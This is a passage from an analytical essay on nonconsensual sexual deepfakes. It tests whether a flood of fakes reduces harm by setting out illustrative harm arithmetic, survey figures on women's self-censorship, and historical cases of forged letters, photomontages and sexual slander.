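Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), citing a *Wired* investigation, reported that dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and one American elected official were still accessible on Grok's own website in June 2026. Moon's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (2026) reported that xAI sued a man in July for using Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children. In November, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, and the company responded with a long statement, much more serious than Musk's first one.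 Eleven months of exposure had made the legal and commercial response harsher.

### People who were never targeted

The spread of these images can also harm people who do not appear in them. A woman may stop posting photographs, turn down a public role or keep quiet about a subject that attracts abuse.

The best figures on this concern women already in public life. UN Women (2026), the United Nations agency for gender equality, reported that 41 percent of the women in its survey censor themselves on social media to avoid abuse, and 19 percent do so in their work. Among journalists and media workers, 45 percent censored themselves on social media in 2025, 1.5 times the share in 2020. The survey covered 641 journalists, activists and human rights defenders from 119 countries, according to City St George's, University of London.

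Only 6 percent of these women said they had been the subject of deepfakes or manipulated images. Even if all of them censored themselves, at least 35 percent of the whole sample censored themselves without having been shown in a fake. This does not show that fakes were the cause, since most of these women probably had insults, threats and unwanted sexual messages in mind, and 12 percent reported that someone had shared their personal images without consent. The figure shows that abuse silences many more people than any one kind of abuse reaches directly, so counting victims misses much of the harm.

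It is harder to say how many ordinary people have stopped posting photographs. The Bangladeshi women and Australian adolescents who worried about fakes had not necessarily withdrawn from anything. Withdrawing may not protect people, since the Tennessee case allegedly began with school photographs, which are hard for a girl to avoid.

The spread of synthetic media could make women more or less likely to withdraw, depending on whether they do so because others might believe a fake or because they do not want anyone to make one.

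### Adding up the harm

A simple formula shows how these effects combine. Let N be the number of victims, b the share of viewers who believe the image, R the harm to a victim's reputation if everybody believes it, and D the belief-independent harm. Then

total harm = N × (bR + D)

The earlier split assigned 6 units to R and 4 to D. If saturation cuts the share of believers from 0.8 to 0.2, harm per victim falls from 0.8 × 6 + 4 = 8.8 units to 0.2 × 6 + 4 = 5.2, a drop of about 41 percent. Total harm still rises if the number of victims grows by a factor of more than 8.8 / 5.2, or about 1.7. These inputs are illustrative, and no study has measured them.

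The formula assumes that people who disbelieve an image do no damage to the victim's reputation, but the experiments with fake videos contradict this. If each disbeliever instead does half as much damage as a believer, harm per victim falls only from 9.4 to 7.6, and total harm rises once the number of victims grows by more than 24%.

| What changes | Harm per victim before | Harm per victim after | Growth in victims that cancels the gain |
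|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 8.8 | 5.2 | 1.69 times |
| Nobody at all believes the image afterwards | 8.8 | 4.0 | 2.20 times |
| Half of viewers still believe it afterwards | 8.8 | 7.0 | 1.26 times |
| R is 9 and D is 1 | 8.2 | 2.8 | 2.93 times |
| R is 3 and D is 7 | 9.4 | 7.6 | 1.24 times |
| Disbelievers inflict half of R | 9.4 | 7.6 | 1.24 times |

The last two rows are identical because, if disbelievers inflict half of a reputational harm of 6, then 3 of those units occur whatever anyone believes and belong in D. The share of harm that does not depend on belief therefore matters most to an individual victim, once it includes the judgement of people who know the picture is fake. It moves the threshold further than any plausible change in the number of believers. With D at 4, even perfect disbelief cannot offset more than a 2.2-fold increase in victims, and with D at 7 it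 cannot offset more than a 1.34-fold increase.

The number of victims matters even more for total harm, because it can keep doubling, while disbelief can at most remove the reputational part of the harm once. The surveys don't measure how much the number of victims has grown. The Australian figure rose from 3.7 to 7.7 percent, but partly because the definition widened. If two-thirds of that ratio reflects real growth, the number of victims increased 1.4-fold, which is between the thresholds of 1.24 and 1.7, so the answer again depends on D.

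Timing makes the outcome worse, because the number of victims has very probably risen already, while the fall in belief from 0.8 to 0.2 is still mostly a forecast. Until belief falls, each new victim suffers the full 8.8 units of harm. If there are 100 victims at the start, the total is 880. If their number triples before viewers become sceptical, the total reaches 2,640. If belief then falls as the hypothesis predicts, the total drops to 1,560. Saturation would then have reduced the harm by two-fifths from its peak, but the harm would still be three-quarters higher than before cheap fakes. For a society that cannot make the apps disappear, the comparison with the peak may be the more useful one.

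Defenders of the hypothesis have two good replies to this arithmetic. One is that new victims may suffer less than earlier ones. Suppose the number of images doubles from 100 to 200, but the extra 100 stay on their makers' phones and cause an average of 2 units of harm each. The total after saturation is then 100 × 5.2 + 100 × 2, or 720, which is below the original 880. The motives people give support this reply a little, since someone who only wants to try out the technology need not share the result. The growth of public requests on forums and X is evidence against it.

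The other reply is that the formula leaves out victims of genuine leaks, who gain if viewers doubt real pictures as well. Suppose there are 200 of them, with the same values of R and D, and the number of people shown in fakes grows from 100 to 250. The harm from fakes rises by 420 units, from 880 to 1,300. If belief in genuine leaks falls only from 0.8 to 0.6, because former partners can vouch for the pictures, the 200 victims gain 240 units and total harm still rises. If belief falls to 0.4, they gain 480 and total harm falls. The real gain is probably smaller, because a woman whose actual body is shown suffers more harm that disbelief cannot undo, so her D is higher.

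The total should also include the harm to people who withdraw without ever being targeted. If the 100 original victims live in a community of 1,000, and a third of the other 900 each give up something worth half a unit, such as a public profile or a job that requires one, that adds 150 units to the original 880. A separate term for this harm would depend on how many people those who withdraw expect to target them, and public disbelief would reduce it only for those who mainly feared that others would believe the picture.

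## How societies adapted to forged letters, altered photographs and sexual rumour

People have forged letters for as long as they have relied on them, and within a few decades of the invention of photography they were pasting heads onto other people's bodies. Each new kind of fake caused alarm and then became ordinary, and people who expect saturation to remove most of the harm can cite this history. But a fake can become ordinary because people stop believing it, learn to check it, punish those who make it, or stop caring about what it shows, and the saturation hypothesis relies mainly on the first of these.

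### The queen of Naples in 1862

Leonardi writes in *Lens on Women and Politics* that obscene photographs of Maria Sophia of Bavaria, the exiled queen of the Two Sicilies in southern Italy, caused an unprecedented scandal in 1862. They were photomontages, allegedly commissioned to discredit her by supporters of Piedmont, the kingdom leading Italian unification. Maria Sophia was a heroine to royalists across Europe, who bought her portrait. At nineteen, she had nursed the wounded and rallied the soldiers through a four-month siege of the fortress of Gaeta, before its surrender in February 1861 sent her into exile in Rome.

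Obscene montages of public figures were already familiar. *Le origini della fotografia pornografica* (Monopoli, 2022), a history of early Italian pornographic photography, reproduces examples from about 1860 that show Pope Pius IX, the general Giuseppe Garibaldi and the statesman Cavour. In November 1861 the papal government ordered all owners of photographic equipment, including amateurs, to declare it. Four of the edict's ten articles dealt with obscene pictures and threatened models, dealers and photographers with punishment. Nobody knows how many montages circulated, because the papal censors kept patchy records.

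Suspicion over the queen's pictures fell on Costanza Vaccari, a photographer who had married into a family with a studio in Rome. Police arrested her on 6 March 1862, after they searched the home of a pro-Piedmont organiser and found notes she had exchanged with her former lover, the commander of the French troops in the city. Two days later she offered to name conspirators in return for immunity for herself and her husband, and money to escape if needed. She then described four photographs of the queen in detail and said an unnamed bonnet-maker had posed for them. Investigators had suspected Vaccari of posing herself, since she looked like the queen. The historian Piero Becchetti thinks she invented the bonnet-maker, because posing could have made her guilty of treason against a monarch. In May the authorities closed the family's studio for making obscene montages of public figures.

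The photographs of the queen may never have existed. As Monopoli recounts, the writer Diego Mormorio points out that Vaccari first mentioned them thirteen days after she began talking. The investigating magistrate did not try to find the bonnet-maker, and the trial papers do not include the pictures. No surviving image matches any of Vaccari's four descriptions, and the ones collectors have reproduced are probably later fakes inspired by the story. Another historian, Marina Miraglia, reported that a Rome museum held lithographs matching the descriptions, but nobody has confirmed this.

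If Mormorio is right, a description of some pictures was enough to cause the scandal, much as some blackmailers today threaten to publish images they do not have. The story also helped the queen's side, because it let the papal government accuse Italian nationalists of spreading pornography. Monopoli concludes, more modestly, that people could believe the story only because such montages were common.

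Hardly anyone seems to have thought the queen had really posed. From the start, the police were looking for the woman whose body had been used. This is close to a case in which everyone who mattered knew the picture was fake, and the queen's reputation survived. Matthews (2003), in *Maria Sophia, the Last Queen of Naples*, quotes an Englishwoman who met her in Rome in 1863 and found that distinguished foreigners were still asking to be presented to the "heroine of Gaeta". The Englishwoman thought her lovely, brave and not very clever, and did not mention any photographs. When Maria Sophia died in 1925, the largest newspaper in Naples gave her two admiring columns on its front page. Haus der Bayerischen Geschichte's *Starke Frauen in der Bayerischen Landesausstellung* now honours her among Bavaria's strong women. The Royal House of Bourbon Two Sicilies' *Commemoration of H.M. Maria Sophia,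 last Queen of the Two Sicilies* reports that Italy's consul general in Munich recently arranged a ceremony in her memory.

This is the most encouraging of the historical cases for the saturation hypothesis, but disbelief was only one of her protections. She also had a heroic reputation that fakes could not destroy, though most of the surviving praise comes from people inclined to admire her. Leonardi also cites a French writer who disapproved of her in 1870 for smoking, fencing and driving out alone at night, all of which she really did. Her family behaved as though the truth could still ruin her. By Matthews's account, she gave birth to twins in 1862 after an affair with a Belgian officer, and her relatives took the children away to prevent a scandal. No source records what she felt about the photographs.

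### Pasted heads and the right to privacy

The American women whose heads appeared on nude bodies later in the century did not have large followings of admirers. *The Face That Launched a Thousand Lawsuits* (2016), by the legal historian Jessica Lake, tells their story and traces the American right to privacy to women who objected to how other people used their pictures. Cheap cameras and printing had made a woman's face easy to copy, and the law gave her few ways to regain control of it. Defamation law required a false statement that damaged her reputation, so it applied more readily to a pasted nude than to an accurate portrait used without permission.

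A flour company printed about 25,000 posters carrying a portrait of Abigail Roberson, a young woman from Rochester, New York, without asking her. The portrait was not obscene, and it was a good and rather flattering likeness. Roberson said that people who recognised her had jeered, and that the shock had put her to bed. In 1902 the state's highest court rejected her claim by four votes to three, on the ground that no right to privacy existed in law. After a public outcry, the legislature in 1903 prohibited the use of a living person's name or picture for advertising or trade without written consent.

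Viewers of the poster believed nothing false about Roberson's body or conduct, except perhaps that she had agreed to appear, but she was still distressed. The legislature was therefore responding to a harm that general disbelief in pictures could not have removed. The statute covered only commercial uses, so it would not have applied to a man who pasted a neighbour's head onto a nude and passed it round a saloon. Courts and legislatures in other states took decades to build wider protection.

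Familiarity with composites did not stop people from producing them either. In 1925 the *New York Evening Graphic*, a tabloid, covered the trial in which Leonard Rhinelander, a rich white New Yorker, tried to annul his marriage to Alice Jones by claiming she had hidden her Black ancestry. To show that her husband must have known, her own lawyer had her partly undress before the jury in a room the judge had closed to the press. The *Graphic* posed actors in a studio, pasted in the faces of the people involved, and published the scene. It called such pictures "composographs" and kept making them because readers bought them. Alice Jones won the case, but the picture had exposed her to the public even though it was labelled as a composite.

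Italy provides a rough test of whether people react less to sexual pictures as they become more common. In an article in Asman, Maina and Malaspina (2025), *Virtual Sex*, Monopoli traces the official response over half a century. A minister complained in 1865 that obscene photographs were corrupting the young. New laws followed in 1888 and 1889, then a national congress against pornography in 1891. In the summer of 1910 police seized 32,000 postcards and 6,500 photographs in about three months. The authorities became more alarmed as the pictures multiplied. But the pictures mostly showed models, and officials worried about the people looking at them, so the episode provides little evidence about whether a named woman would have suffered less as such pictures spread.

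### Edited celebrities and the leaks of 2014

Photo-editing software reached ordinary computers in the 1990s, and enthusiasts soon began trading doctored nudes of actresses in internet discussion groups and then on dedicated websites. Many sites labelled the pictures as fakes, and users praised the best work. By the 2000s, anyone who searched for a famous actress's name with the word "nude" could expect to find mostly forgeries, so something like saturation with fake nudes existed for this one group of women twenty years before deepfakes.

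On 31 August 2014 an anonymous user posted private pictures of dozens of celebrities, nearly all of them women, on the message board 4chan. Thieves had tricked the women into revealing the passwords to their online accounts. Newspapers treated the collection as genuine within a day, several of the women confirmed that their pictures were real, and millions of people went looking for the pictures. This reaction suggests that two decades of fake celebrity nudes had not taught the public to doubt such pictures.

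The earlier arithmetic helps to explain why. Suppose that only 5 in every 100 nude pictures of an actress online were real. The stolen pictures arrived in a large batch, with an account of the theft, and looked like phone snapshots. If those features were 200 times as common among real pictures as among fakes, the odds that a picture was real rose from 5:95 to 1,000:95, and the probability from 5 percent to about 91 percent. These figures are invented, but they show how information about where a picture came from can outweigh a high rate of fakes.

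A few of the women said that their pictures were fake, and reporters mostly did not pursue the question. This may have worked for some of them, though we would not know if it had. One athlete's denial failed when her lawyers asked websites to remove the pictures on the ground that she had been under 18 when they were taken. She could not make that legal claim without admitting that the pictures were real.

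The best-known victim, the actress Jennifer Lawrence, told *Vanity Fair* that autumn that the theft was a sex crime, not a scandal. She had started writing an apology, then decided she had nothing to apologise for. The harm to her did not depend on whether anyone believed the images were real. Seven years later she told the same magazine that her trauma would "exist forever", because anyone could look at her body at any time without her consent.

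Jennifer Lawrence's career did not suffer after her nude photographs were stolen and published in 2014, and changed attitudes explain this better than the spread of fakes does. In 1984 Vanessa Williams, the first Black woman to win the Miss America pageant, gave up her crown because *Penthouse* was about to publish nude photographs that she said she had never agreed to release. Nobody doubted that either woman's photographs were real. The pageant's organisers blamed Williams, but most commentators in 2014 blamed the thieves. In 2015 the head of the pageant apologised to Williams on stage. The comparison is not exact, because a beauty queen faced stronger demands for respectability than a film star.

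American courts jailed several men for the thefts. In the first half of 2015, Reddit and Twitter banned intimate images posted without consent, and Google agreed to remove such images from search results at the request of the person shown. Fakes had circulated for twenty years without provoking a comparable response. Famous women had grown used to fakes, or had at least given up suing over them, and women who were not famous, such as Noelle Martin, had no reason to expect them.

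### Pamphlets against Marie Antoinette

Marie Antoinette, queen of France from 1774, is the clearest historical example of a woman targeted by many sexual fabrications. Printed pamphlets accused her of affairs with her brother-in-law, her women friends and many courtiers. The stories were often in verse, sometimes illustrated, and so extravagant that readers might have taken them as entertainment.

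Historians disagree about when people read sexual libels against the French royal family. Robert Darnton, in *The Forbidden Best-Sellers of Pre-Revolutionary France* (1995), used a Swiss publisher's order books to show that scandalous books sold widely before 1789, and argued that they weakened respect for the monarchy. But the most successful books on his list attacked the previous king, Louis XV, and his mistress Madame du Barry. Simon Burrows, in *Blackmail, Scandal and Revolution* (2006), found little sign that obscene pamphlets about Marie Antoinette circulated in France before the Revolution. French exiles in London wrote them largely to extort money by threatening to publish. The French government bought the stock, and the police locked the copies in the Bastille. These payments encouraged more exiles to try the same thing. After a crowd captured the fortress in July 1789, booksellers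 printed the stories in large numbers.

If Burrows is right, the pamphlets cannot have done much to bring about the Revolution, and they became widespread only after the queen had lost much of her protection. Lynn Hunt sees the pamphlets of those later years as expressing fear of women with political power. The sexual accusations continued at the queen's trial in October 1793, when the journalist Jacques Hébert accused her of incest with her eight-year-old son. She appealed to the mothers in the room, and witnesses described a stir of sympathy. The court executed her for treason two days later, and historians have since confirmed that she had sent French military plans to Austria. The sexual stories may have made the verdict easier to accept, but the court would probably have executed her without them.

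Another French historian, Roger Chartier, has questioned whether reading such things changed anybody's mind, since people can enjoy a scandalous story without believing it. This is very near to what defenders of saturation expect of us. Even so, a reader who doubts each story may come to suspect the woman in general. Suppose he gives each of twenty separate stories only a 5 percent chance of being true. If he treats them as independent, the chance that at least one is true is

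1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

or 64 percent. He would be wrong to treat them as independent if a handful of blackmailers had made them all up, but readers seldom know that. The sum also marks a limit on what a flood of fakes can do. When fakes are spread over everybody, finding one of a particular woman tells a viewer almost nothing about her. When a few people aim twenty fakes at her alone, viewers may take the number itself as evidence.

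An earlier scandal had shown that exposing a forgery need not clear the person it names. In 1785 a confidence trickster, Jeanne de La Motte, persuaded Cardinal de Rohan that Queen Marie Antoinette wanted him to buy her a very expensive diamond necklace in secret. An accomplice forged the queen's letters and signed the contract "Marie Antoinette de France", although French queens signed with their first names alone. A prostitute impersonated the queen at a night meeting in the gardens of Versailles. The trial publicly established all of this, yet the queen's reputation ended up worse than before. The judges acquitted the cardinal, which implied that a sensible man might well believe the queen would write such letters and agree to such a meeting. The lawyers' printed briefs sold thousands of copies. La Motte escaped from prison to London and published memoirs in which she claimed to have been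 the queen's lover.

### Words that anyone could invent

People have always known that anyone can invent a rumour without a machine or special skill, yet sexual slander still harms its targets. This suggests that knowing something is easy to fabricate is not enough to protect people from it.

Sexual insults mattered a great deal in early modern London. Laura Gowing's *Domestic Dangers* (1996) examines the church courts between about 1570 and 1640, where women brought most of the defamation suits, usually because someone had called them a whore. Neighbours often used the word in quarrels about debts, noise or children, and women sued even though listeners understood that it might not refer to any particular sexual act. A losing defendant typically had to do penance by asking the woman's forgiveness in front of the minister and neighbours. This remedy was well designed because the people who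 had heard the insult learned together that the speaker had taken it back. It created something like common knowledge within one parish, which a label on a picture or a private denial does not.

The ordinary courts were less helpful. Under the common law, a woman could sue over a spoken sexual insult only if she proved that she had lost something measurable because of it, such as an offer of marriage. Parliament took defamation away from the church courts in 1855, which left most women with no remedy. In *Lynch v Knight* (1861), a husband had sent his wife away after hearing a story about her, and the House of Lords still rejected her claim. One of the judges, Lord Campbell, called the state of the law unsatisfactory. The Slander of Women Act 1891 allowed a woman to sue over words that "impute unchastity or adultery" without proving any loss. People had known for centuries that such lies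 were told about women, but Parliament still considered the lies so likely to hurt that courts should presume damage.

That counts against the idea that familiarity with fabrication is enough to reduce its harm, but sexual slander did lose much of its force over the long run. Robert Shoemaker's *The Decline of Public Insult in London* (2000) shows that defamation suits fell away during the eighteenth century. He argues that as the city grew and reputation came to rest on other things, people depended less on what neighbours shouted in the street. Parliament repealed the Slander of Women Act in 2013. By then few people in England thought that a false story about an unmarried woman's sex life would normally ruin her, and a law that protected only women's chastity looked insulting. Londoners were no better at spotting lies in 2013 than in 1613, but they attached less shame to what the lies were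 about.

In 1983 the American magazine *Hustler* printed a mock advertisement, labelled as a parody in small print, in which the famous conservative preacher Jerry Falwell appeared to recall a drunken sexual encounter with his mother. The jury rejected Falwell's defamation claim because no reasonable person could take the advertisement as fact, but awarded him $200,000 for emotional distress. The jurors plainly thought that a sexual fabrication could injure someone even if nobody believed it. In 1988 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the award to protect satire of public figures, but it did not rule that Falwell had suffered no distress. He kept his ministry and his following, as one would expect of a powerful man with a loyal audience.

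### Seals, signatures and cross-examination

Of the three, societies have adapted best to forged documents. Medieval monks forged many charters, often to prove rights they sincerely thought they had. People who depended on documents responded by adding seals and listing witnesses. They also wrote agreements out twice on one sheet and cut it along a wavy line, so that only the true halves would fit together. England's Statute of Frauds (1677) required signatures on many contracts, and several witnesses for a will that left land. From 1854, English civil courts let witnesses compare disputed handwriting with any genuine sample.

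People went on trusting letters in general, but made the important ones harder and more dangerous to forge. None of these safeguards was perfect. In 1894, for example, French handwriting experts helped to convict an innocent army officer, Alfred Dreyfus, of spying.

Checking whether a document is genuine works best when someone powerful wants the answer. In 1568 the Scottish lords who had overthrown Mary, Queen of Scots produced letters, supposedly hers, that suggested she had committed adultery with the Earl of Bothwell and helped plan her husband's murder. Mary called them forgeries. English commissioners compared the handwriting with hers, but she never had the chance to examine the letters. Elizabeth I announced that neither side had proved its case, which suited her, but she kept Mary prisoner, so the doubt about the letters did not protect Mary. The originals later disappeared, and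 historians still argue over whether they were genuine.

Charles Stewart Parnell, the Irish nationalist leader, eventually cleared his name. In April 1887 *The Times* printed a letter in which he seemed to excuse a political murder. Parnell told Parliament at once that it was a forgery, but many of his opponents believed it for almost two years, until a special commission questioned Richard Pigott, the journalist who had sold the newspaper this letter and others. Parnell's lawyer asked Pigott to write some words, and he misspelled "hesitancy" just as the forger had. Pigott fled and killed himself. Members of Parliament rose to cheer Parnell, and *The Times* paid him £5,000.

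Less than two years after that ovation, a divorce court heard, correctly, that Parnell had long been living with another man's wife. His party split, and he died in 1891 with his career in ruins. The forged letter, which accused him of condoning murder, had done him no lasting harm. This contrast is good evidence that belief matters enormously to a politician's career, as defenders of saturation say. But it took a public inquiry with the power to summon the forger to discredit the letter. His denial and the general knowledge that letters can be forged had done little for him until then.

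### Why people trusted photographs

In *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (2023), the philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote argues that social practices made photographs trustworthy. Newspapers had rules about altering pictures, editors sacked people who broke them, and viewers knew something about who had taken a picture and who would answer for it. The camera alone was not enough, because photographers could always stage a scene, paste a negative or write a false caption. Many people alarmed by deepfakes assume instead that photographs were trusted because a camera records whatever is in front of it, so that software able to imitate the camera destroys the basis of that trust. Habgood-Coote concludes that deepfakes have more precedent than they seem to, and that writers have looked too much to technology for solutions.

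The history of doctored news photographs supports him. In 1950 opponents of Senator Millard Tydings of Maryland distributed a picture that combined photographs of him and Earl Browder, who had led the American Communist Party until 1945, so that they seemed to be in close conversation. The caption said that it was a composite. Tydings lost his seat, though he had other problems that year, and a Senate committee later condemned the picture. People blamed the campaign for breaking the rules and did not conclude that news photographs in general were worthless.

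Habgood-Coote argues against people who fear a collapse of trust, but his argument also counts against people who hope for one. If trust in a picture depends on where it came from, millions of anonymous fakes need not weaken belief in a picture from a credible person, who in gossip about a colleague may be her former boyfriend. Wells and Crippen expect viewers to stop treating realistic pictures as records, whereas Habgood-Coote's account implies that most would keep asking who sent them. That helps a woman if the fake of her comes from an unknown account, but not if it comes from someone the viewers trust.

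His argument is also weak here because the practices he describes belonged to newspapers, courts and archives. No editor checked the pictures passed round a barracks or a school, where most fabricated intimate images do their damage.

### What did the adapting

The cases do not all support the same conclusion, and several things usually changed at once. The table gives a judgement on what mainly limited the damage in each case and how far a private person could rely on the same protection.

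| Case | What chiefly limited the damage | Would it help a private person today? |
|---|---|---|
| Maria Sophia, 1862 | A heroic reputation, with disbelief in support | Partly; friends may disbelieve, but strangers know nothing else about her |
| Marie Antoinette | Nothing that lasted | Her case is a warning about many fakes aimed at one person |
| Pasted heads and stolen portraits | Law, slowly and in part | Yes, where the law covers private sharing and police enforce it |
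| Sexual slander in London | Public retraction, then weaker shame | Retraction could help in a school or workplace |
| Parnell's letters | An inquiry that exposed the forger | Rarely; few people can get one |
| The 2014 leaks | Sympathy for the victims | Only where her family and employer share it |

General disbelief alone has protected people poorly. It probably helped Maria Sophia, and it may be why actresses rarely lose parts over edited nudes, but these women were famous and the public had plenty of other information about them. Verification has worked far better. However, it developed for wills, contracts and banknotes, where people lost money if they were fooled and would pay to avoid it. People who enjoy a rumour have no such reason to check it. A bank also needs to know only whether a signature is genuine, and a forged cheque does no more harm once it is detected. A fake intimate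 picture, by contrast, may still humiliate a girl in front of classmates who know for certain that it is fake.

Changes in sexual norms seem to have helped women accused of unchastity more than any other adaptation did, whether the accusations were true or false. This gives reason for hope, but the change does not depend on fakes. Norms loosened in England while slander remained just as easy, and between 1984 and 2014 they loosened for women whose photographs everyone accepted as real. Norms have also changed more slowly in some places than in others. In the Bangladeshi families that Sultana and colleagues describe, a sexual accusation can still do much of the harm it would have done to a woman in London in 1613.

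The other difficulty in applying these cases to synthetic media is speed. Parliament took 36 years to repair the gap it had made in 1855, and another 122 to judge the repair unnecessary. Forging letters took time and skill, so the institutions that caught forgers could keep up. One user of a modern app can make more fakes in an afternoon than a montage studio could in a year.

The record is also skewed towards people who recovered. Queens, politicians and actresses left portraits, obituaries and lawsuits. A shop assistant in the 1890s who quietly moved away after someone pasted their head onto a nude would have left almost no records. We know that societies survived these fakes, but much less about how many of the people depicted in them recovered.
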